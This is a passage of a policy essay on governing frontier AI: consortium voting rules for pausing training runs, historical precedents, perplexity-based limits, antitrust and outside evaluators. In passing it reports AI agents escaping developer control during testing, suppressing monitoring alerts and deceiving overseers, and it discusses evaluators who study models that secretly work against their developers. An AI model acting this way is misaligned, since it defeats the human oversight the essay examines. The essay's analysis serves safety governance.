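The American defence figure is about 150 times the annual budget of Britain's institute, at $1.33 to the pound, and 1,350 times what Congress set aside for America's institute in 2024. But much of the defence money pays for drones and other unmanned vehicles, some may pay for checking that they work safely, and none is for building a frontier model.

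Britain's spending allows a fairer comparison because the same government announced both figures within two months. It promised up to 50 times as much for a supercomputer as it put into launching the Alignment Project. The supercomputer will also serve climate and medical research, and alignment researchers could use some of its computing time. Even so, a government that expected to lose control of AI within a few years would probably split the money differently.

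Public alignment budgets may look small partly because governments expect companies to pay for the work. A government that owned a frontier project would have to fund alignment itself. Britain's institute suggests that public bodies can hire good safety researchers, but nothing in the spending totals suggests that any treasury has planned for alignment on the scale a national project would need.

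### What would change if a government owned the project

Some of the Trump administration's reasons for leaving companies alone wouldn't apply to a project of its own. Testing a government model can't violate a company's free speech, and a federal project wouldn't face differing state rules. A president who dislikes regulation could still be strict with his own laboratory, as Admiral Rickover was with the Navy's reactors. Officials might also be more cautious than they were over Fable 5 if they had built the model and expected to be blamed for its misuse.

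A national project would still fear losing to China, probably more than a regulator does. The habits the Pentagon showed towards Anthropic would also remain, since the military would probably be the project's main customer or owner. Engineers who doubted a system would then work for the officials who wanted it, without Anthropic's other customers to fall back on.

Most of this evidence concerns one American president. Biden asked developers for reports that Trump didn't want, and VOA quotes a Democratic member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. How a government behaves as an owner could change just as sharply after an election, in either direction. A long training run might start under one president and finish under another.

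The Super Intelligence Force's report will be an early test of how Washington responds to AI risks. If it describes evidence that would lead Washington to slow American developers or halt a government project, it will go further than the June order did. If it presents every risk as a reason to move faster than China, an assessor should expect a national project under the same leaders to respond to risks the same way.

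## Judge a consortium by how it decides

A new president can reverse how a national project treats risk. In a consortium, several governments or companies would have to change their minds, so its policy should be steadier. Needing their agreement also makes the consortium slow, which protects people only when the delayed action is dangerous.

Vetoes cause part of the delay. A member whose consent is required can withhold it over safety or over something unrelated, such as where to put the laboratory. Members also want a share of the work for their own companies and scientists, so the project has to fit together parts that separate teams built. The member that hosts the project or employs its engineers learns of a problem first, and the others have to decide whether to believe its account before they vote.

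### Starting a run and stopping one

Suppose five states run a joint AI project with one vote each, and they are considering a training run that is in fact too dangerous. The evidence is mixed, so each state, judging independently, has a 60% chance of seeing the danger.

If all five must agree to start the run, it goes ahead only when all five miss the danger, about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). But if the evidence appears during the run and stopping also requires all five to agree, the run stops only when all five see the danger, about 8% of the time, and continues the other 92%.

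| Votes needed to start or stop | Dangerous run starts | Dangerous run carries on |
|---|---|---|
| One state decides alone | 40% | 40% |
| Three of the five | 32% | 32% |
| All five | 1% | 92% |

The project can avoid the 92% by making permission expire. If all five states must renew their approval of every run each month, any one of them can stop a run by not renewing. Giving every member the power to stop a run directly has the same effect.

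This protection can also block safe runs. If each state had a 20% chance of objecting to a safe run, a majority would approve it 94% of the time, but all five would approve it only 33% of the time. A project that blocked two-thirds of its safe runs could soon lose its lead to a rival with simpler rules. Members could also trade their votes for favours. For example, a state that wanted a data centre could refuse to renew until it got one.

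The 1% also depends on the states judging independently. If all five rely on one report from the company that trains the model, and that report misses the danger 40% of the time, they will all be wrong together and the run will start 40% of the time under any of these rules. An assessor should therefore check whether members have their own experts inside the project. The assessor should also check what happens by default if members disagree halfway through a run.

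### Delay at ITER, caution at CERN

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in southern France. In December 2003 the six partners of the time split evenly between sites in France and Japan, and they took 18 months to settle on France. When the partners signed the treaty in 2006, they expected to build the reactor for about €5 billion and switch it on in 2016. In 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034 and asked for about €5 billion more, on top of an earlier estimate of roughly €20 billion.

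The members contribute mostly parts rather than money, because each wants its own industry to learn the technology. South Korea agreed to make four of the nine sections of the steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel, and Europe agreed to make the other five. Some of the first sections didn't match closely enough to weld, and engineers also found cracks in cooling pipes. In early 2022, the French nuclear safety regulator refused to let assembly continue.

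Some of ITER's delay would have happened under any owner, since nobody had built such a machine before and the pandemic disrupted the work. But very little of it was a choice to be careful, and the clearest safety stop came from an outside regulator. An AI consortium that fell this far behind schedule would lose a lead of a few months before it had trained anything.

Before CERN started its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that the collisions might create black holes or other objects that would destroy the Earth. Two of them asked a court in Hawaii to stop the collider, and the judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. CERN had published a safety study in 2003 and asked a new group of five physicists to update it.

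The group reported in June 2008 that there was no danger. Its main argument was that cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the planet, while one made in the collider might move slowly enough to stay inside. So the physicists also looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap fast-moving black holes and still exist.

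Four of the five physicists worked at CERN. A committee of outside scientists that advises CERN's governing council endorsed the report, but some critics were not satisfied. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued that how far we can trust a calculation of a tiny risk depends on how likely the calculation is to be right. Suppose the physicists put the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that they made a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is one in 10,000. The overall risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times their estimate.

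CERN did better than the Manhattan Project, which kept its calculation about igniting the atmosphere secret. CERN published its argument that the Large Hadron Collider was safe, so outsiders could read and criticize it. Shared ownership by 20 governments may have encouraged that openness, but it did not lead to a review by people with no stake in the collider, and the review that did take place did not delay the start.

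A more ordinary accident did slow CERN down. Nine days after the first beam went round, a faulty connection between two magnets failed and damaged dozens of them. Repairs took over a year. CERN then ran the collider at half its design energy, because other connections might fail too, even though physicists at an American collider, the Tevatron, were also searching for the Higgs boson. In 2011 CERN put off the full repair by a year to keep looking for the Higgs, and it announced the discovery in July 2012.

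That is decent evidence that a consortium with a lead will give up some of its lead to be careful. But CERN was protecting its own equipment, as any owner would, and even at half energy its machine was more than three times as powerful as the Tevatron.

### One dominant member

Intelsat avoided much of ITER's trouble because one member had enough power to act. The interim agreement of August 1964 gave votes in proportion to investment. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, held 61% for the United States and managed the system. Western European countries together held 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia shared the rest. The first satellite, Early Bird, went up in April 1965, less than eight months after the agreement, though Comsat had ordered it beforehand.

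Important decisions needed 73.5% of the vote, which was the largest member's share plus 12.5 percentage points. The United States could block anything alone but couldn't force through a major decision, and the Europeans could block one if they voted together. They still depended on Comsat, which was both the biggest investor and the manager, for much of their technical information. European members resented this. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped any member's vote at 40% and moved management to an international staff over the rest of the decade.

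Intelsat's voting rules could therefore restrain the United States on big decisions, but they took almost nine years to become more equal. Its members never had to vote on whether to stop something dangerous. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971.

### A leader that offers to share

The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for a leader handing its lead to a consortium. On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control every dangerous step in atomic energy, starting with uranium mining. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked, and no state would be able to use a veto to protect itself from punishment for cheating.

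Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order: ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks first, then discuss controls. It would also have kept its veto. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to open their country to inspectors and stop their own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs, under an authority that American allies would dominate. The Soviet plan would have required the Americans to disarm with no assurance that anyone else had. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without them.

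The United States kept building and testing bombs while it negotiated. It tested one at Bikini Atoll two weeks after Baruch's speech, and its stockpile grew from about nine bombs in 1946 to about 170 in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test. Historians disagree about whether either side meant its offer, but the order of the steps would have been a serious obstacle even if both had been sincere. China has a similar objection to Amodei's call for a slower pace, which would also start with the countries that are ahead.

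### A consortium with a rival

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read all of human DNA by 2005. It grew into a consortium of laboratories in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, later called Celera, would do it in three years.

The Wellcome Trust, the charity that funded the British share, greatly increased its grant within days of Venter's announcement. That autumn the consortium moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 it moved the draft up to the spring of 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House on 26 June 2000.

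The consortium had planned to finish each stretch of DNA to a high standard as it went along. To go faster, it instead produced a draft with many gaps and fixed them later. By the time the finished version came out in April 2003, Celera had turned to developing drugs. Throughout the project, American agencies set aside 3 to 5% of their genome budgets to study its ethical and social effects.

A consortium of public laboratories and charities, with no shareholders, reacted to a rival much as the race models predict. It lowered its standards while the rival was close and raised them again afterwards. It is encouraging that the standards recovered, but this was possible only because the work could be corrected, and a loss of control of an AI system might be impossible to correct.

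Very little of this evidence comes from consortia that held a lead. CERN was ahead of the Tevatron, Intelsat dominated commercial satellites, and the Human Genome Project was arguably ahead when Venter entered. None of them was developing a technology likely to escape its owners' control. The atomic authority would have developed one, but it was never created.

### Designs for a joint AI project

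Proposals for AI borrow from these bodies and differ most in who could call a pause. The most detailed is Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", by the philosopher William MacAskill, who presents it as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The consortium would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would get 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%.

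Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders, so the United States has to persuade at least five other founders. MacAskill's list of major decisions covers the goals that developers train into the AI, releasing its weights and deploying it. It doesn't include starting or pausing a training run, so the United States could start, continue or pause one without the other members' agreement.

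The other founders would have some physical means of stopping it. Half the data centres would be in the United States and the rest spread among the other members, and leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches. MacAskill also wants to split the encrypted weights among the founders, so that using them would require the agreement of six. He intends these measures to stop the United States from seizing the project, not to settle arguments about safety. But if each new use of a model required unlocking its weights, any four founders could block it by refusing, and permission would expire by default, as in the five-state example. If the members unlocked the weights once and left them open, they would no longer have this protection when trouble appeared.

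MacAskill expects a joint project to be cautious mainly because it would have a bigger lead. Members would agree to stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project, and it would pay for runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner in exchange for being able to stop and start. This is partly sensible, because a merged project would have only Chinese developers as close rivals, which lengthens its lead, and the American companies would no longer press each other to hurry. But the project would certainly do the larger runs, while any pause would depend on a vote. MacAskill also worries that bureaucracy could make the project fall behind or handle a dangerous system incompetently.

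States outside the consortium that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to its AI, a share of the equity and a promise that members wouldn't use AI against their sovereignty. Outside states that didn't stop would lose AI-related trade. MacAskill would encourage China to join, though not as a founder. These terms are more generous to the laggard than Baruch's offer, but the laggard would still have to stop first and trust the leader's promises.

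In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further and proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. A worldwide moratorium would stop everyone else from training models above a set amount of computing power. With no rivals, MAGIC could pause without falling behind. That makes it the design that makes slowing down easiest, provided that every state able to build such models joins and can't cheat. Getting those states to agree to a treaty would be much harder than pausing afterwards.

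People use "a CERN for AI" to mean several things, and some of them could not pause a frontier project. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes an AI Safety Project and compares it with CERN and ITER. The project would bring researchers together to work on AI safety and give them computing power and access to advanced models. It would invest in alignment without holding a lead. Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, warn that companies might not give the project enough access to their models, and that it could draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they may be more useful.

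Belfield's American-led partnership of allied governments and companies would start with a pilot, grow according to the results, absorb the remaining frontier projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. Growing in stages gives the partners regular chances to stop. The stronger checks in his paper come from national regulation, under which a developer might have to make a case that a training run is acceptably safe and get approval before starting. As in the five-state example, it is easier to withhold approval than to order a stop. But if the regulator works for the government that leads the partnership, it would be inspecting its own employer. Belfield also expects these institutions to take years or decades to build, far longer than anyone's lead.

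### What developers have agreed together

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as their standing organisation for joint work on safety. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members started a fund of just over $10 million for safety research and in 2025 agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This cooperation helps with problems that every member wants to solve, but the Forum has no power to make a member stop a training run.

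In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind. They wrote that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for coordinating did not yet exist. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a pause.

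The signers' reasons differed widely. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The signatures show that many people at competing companies accept the problem that the race models describe, but they don't commit any employer to anything. Anthropic later told investors in its prospectus that Amodei's call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", a line that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

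### A common limit measured by perplexity

Pachocki's November 2026 proposal is more specific about what companies would agree on. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and base their common limits partly on it.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that really did come next. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

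log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the correct second token, and so on through n tokens. A perfect predictor would score 0. If the score uses natural logarithms, as is usual, it can be converted into the typical probability the model gives to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
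|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.82 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

OpenAI measured its scores on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft used the same sample and tokenization, so its figure is directly comparable.

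Other companies divide text differently, which distorts the comparison. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total score of 96. A model that divides the passage into 120 tokens scores 0.80 per token, while one that divides it into 180 scores 0.53 and looks far more advanced. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple limit would restrict Anthropic first, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. OpenAI staff quickly replied that they could adjust for this. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested measuring per byte of text instead. That would remove the effect of token size, but companies would still need a shared set of test data.

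Kaplan raised a worse problem, which is that perplexity misses what a model gains after pre-training. thezvi notes that OpenAI's base models hardly improved on this measure in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while their abilities grew enormously through later training. A perplexity limit in 2023 could have allowed nearly all of that progress.

Pachocki concedes this and lists other weaknesses, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* summarises. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task, so developers can't use a score to predict which dangerous ability will appear. Some text is impossible to predict, and nobody knows how close to zero a model's score could get. As models approach the lowest possible score, smaller improvements in it will mean larger jumps in intelligence.

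Companies could also cheat. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman suggests that a developer could easily worsen its perplexity score while barely hurting the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a company could sabotage its score on a known dataset. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. If the limit applied to finished models instead, he argues, companies would keep discovering better methods and could leap ahead once it was lifted.

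The proposal doesn't yet commit anyone to stopping. Pachocki named no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He suggests that one milestone that would let developers go further is a successor to the monitors that check a model's written reasoning. But he didn't specify how developers would measure success or who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*. OpenAI has since said that the test for passing the first limit should be whether people can monitor the models.

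What the leading company gives up depends on where the limit is set. If the limit is beyond every existing model, the leader reaches it first and waits while its rivals catch up, so it may give up its whole lead, and OpenAI's offer would be a real sacrifice. If the leader has already passed the limit in private, the limit mainly holds back everyone else, and the offer would be a commercial advantage.

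### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement among competitors to slow down may also be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a bare agreement to limit output as unlawful without examining its effects. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown the same way, however good its purpose. A court would probably be more lenient toward companies that shared safety research while each set its own schedule.

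Competitors have used safety to justify limiting competition before. American engineers once banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow down together. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, called this "moat-digging" and suspects that the companies want protection from competitors. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse. Ferguson, Hanley and Rao have some reason for suspicion, since existing companies would gain a great deal from a slowdown that kept new firms out. Competition law has also protected the public against companies that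 agreed to do less, as when the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases beyond the legal minimum (Clubic, *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*).

Antitrust officials are more relaxed about cooperation that doesn't affect the pace of AI development. Since 2014, the American agencies have told companies that they can generally share technical information about cyber threats. The Justice Department is considering similar guidance on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Such guidance would make it easier for a company to warn a rival about a way models escape from tests. It would not clearly cover an agreement on when to train or release a model, and it couldn't stop private parties from suing.

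Some lawyers think existing law is flexible enough. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe are lawful because they increase output in the long run. The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put it to a panel of contributors. A company that slows down on its own faces none of this risk. A law that bound every developer would avoid most of it, because developers would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with competitors.

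## Test whether outside scrutiny is real

A company that slows down under a law or a pact needs to know that its rivals are slowing down too, so outsiders have to be able to check each developer. But a leading developer can let outsiders in mainly to look responsible. Whether the scrutiny is real depends on who chooses and pays the inspectors, what they can see, whether they may publish without the developer's consent, and who can act on what they find.

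Who chooses and pays an auditor can affect what the auditor reports. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment at several hundred of these factories. For half of them, picked at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and sent a second team to recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much payment mattered by itself. Alignment is much harder to measure than smoke, so an auditor friendly to an AI company has more room for generous judgement.

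### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026, is one of the deepest outside looks at a frontier company so far. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though developers give it access to their models and free computing credits. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. Anthropic invited METR in despite this criticism.

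The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw data on training and computing power, internal surveys and the test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. At the old pace, a year of recent progress would have taken Anthropic between 18 months and almost three years.

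METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but a pace 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised it. The index may exaggerate the acceleration because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR was confident that Anthropic hadn't simply increased its training compute faster than before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

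Including unreleased models changed the result. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from a jump with Mythos. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. METR also found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which it could only discover by comparing it with a private version.

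METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let the company remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It had also refused a few of METR's requests for data. METR complained that the public now had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considered ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

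That is a serious reason, because if METR is worried about AI research speeding up, it shouldn't want every developer to learn how Anthropic did it. But a company could use the same reason to hide almost any evidence that it was moving too fast, so someone outside the company should decide what to cut. thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should see the full report. A committee could read it in private without revealing anything to rivals.

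Nobody outside Anthropic had to act on the findings. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its scaling policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If she is right, the company should be taking whatever precautions it attached to that threshold, but Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised the company would publish its own analysis.

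### What the September pledges have delivered

On 15 October, before the study came out, Anthropic gave six METR employees the access that Amodei had proposed for embedded evaluators. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. Anthropic can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR can say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the cuts, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

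The November study was a separate project under the older, looser terms. It's hard to see how Anthropic could have made such heavy cuts under the October terms, unless it counted everything that speeds up its research as architecture. A report as unwelcome as the November study, published under the October terms, would be good evidence the scrutiny is real.

METR was the only evaluator with this much access when Anthropic announced it. Evaluators with less access who do narrow reviews need permission to publish. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture for this, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't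 do other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do honest work, but it has more to lose than METR by annoying Anthropic.

OpenAI's programme is further from what its chief executive promised. On 12 September Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic and give evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. The details come from OpenAI's and the evaluators' announcements, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

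| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, and a narrower study than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, and no publishing about internal-only models |
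| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI pre-approves the employees Apollo can talk to. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody in the programme can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk.

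Apollo may publish its own conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to cut anything just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which is a useful protection because repeated refusals would be a warning sign.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen access over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. It is also voluntarily giving the evaluators code, training data and unfinished models, far more than outsiders get when they test a finished product. The larger gap, as thezvi points out, is that none of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was a main purpose of embedding them.

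The programme also began after OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes their account, but employees on the approved list may still be wary of saying much.

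Even good access is of little use to outside investigators without enough time. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

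### A voluntary accord and binding laws

OpenAI says its evaluator programme also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the Accord on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Signing was voluntary, and the Accord sets no penalty for breaking it.

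On 3 December the companies met members of Trump's task force and agreed on some deadlines, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety, and should announce a process for keeping its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews its compliance.

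Public deadlines are useful because anyone can see whether a company has named an auditor by December 31. But the auditors are due a month before the standards they are supposed to check, and the companies will write those standards. Each company also picks its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. A company could meet every deadline by hiring a firm that reports only to its board.

State laws are harder to ignore. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law aimed at frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in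 danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has made audits mandatory as well as reports.

The reporting rule in California's SB 53 has a significant gap. A loss of control counts as a critical incident if it kills or injures someone, or if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and began during an evaluation, so a lawyer could argue that OpenAI didn't have to report it. SB 53 also doesn't let the state stop a training run.

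When California did act, it used older laws. On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its evaluators, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance. He wants a court to order changes to its practices and take away any profits it made from unsafe ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, and no court has yet ruled on the claims. The order would matter much more than the fines, because the state is asking for $2,500 per violation. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted 80 incidents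 as one violation each, OpenAI would owe $200,000.

The suit shows that outsiders can act on what they learn. But some of the evidence came from OpenAI itself, including a report it published in October about agents that could suppress monitoring alerts. Lawyers at other companies will have noticed, and companies that choose what to disclose will disclose less if openness brings lawsuits. That makes a legal duty to report more valuable, because it increases the risk of staying quiet.

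### Inside a classified project

If a government ran the leading project, these state laws would probably not apply to it, and secrecy would make it harder for anyone to check it.

**Legislators** might hear about the project without being able to judge it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, attended a briefing on a secret surveillance programme. He couldn't discuss it with his staff or any expert, so he wrote to Vice-President Dick Cheney that he couldn't judge it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter as proof that he had objected. A briefing about an AI system's alignment would be at least as technical. Better access doesn't guarantee independence. From 1946 a joint committee of Congress had a legal right to full information about the American atomic programme, but it became one of the programme's strongest supporters.

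**Courts** often accept the government's word about what has to stay secret. In 1948 an Air Force bomber testing secret equipment crashed in Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the families saw it about half a century later, it described a poorly maintained plane and contained very little about the equipment. An appeals court still declined to reopen the case in 2005, because details of the bomber might have been sensitive in 1953. An accident report on an AI project would be easier to withhold, since almost any account of a model's failure also describes the model.

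**Inspectors general**, the watchdogs inside American government departments, can see classified material and sometimes use it well. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, documented abuses in the agency's secret interrogation programme, although the public did not see most of his report until 2009. But the defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating a sensitive matter, though he must tell Congress why. The president can remove inspectors, and Trump dismissed about 17 in one night in January 2025. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

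**The press** depends on leaks, and people who leak secrets can go to prison. In December 2005, *The New York Times* revealed the programme that had worried Rockefeller, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. Near the brink, a delay that long might exceed the project's lead.

Published designs for a centralised project would have it keep its technical secrets but tell overseers what it can do. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that several separate groups, including legislators, should know what the most capable systems can do and how insiders are using them. In a 2024 article for TIME, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that developers disclose new capabilities, the goals they train into their models and their arguments that the models are safe, and that the law protect whistleblowers. They were writing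 about companies, but a government could publish nearly all the same information, except news of new capabilities, without helping or alarming a rival.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a working US precedent for independent inspection of secret government plants. Congress created it in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. Its staff can see classified material, and some work permanently at the sites. The energy secretary must publicly accept or reject the board's published recommendations. The board can't shut down a plant just because it is unsafe. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting the board's access, which Congress restored by law the following year. An AI version would need staff able to follow a training run and the power to stop one, because waiting months for an answer to a recommendation would be too slow.

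### When members inspect each other

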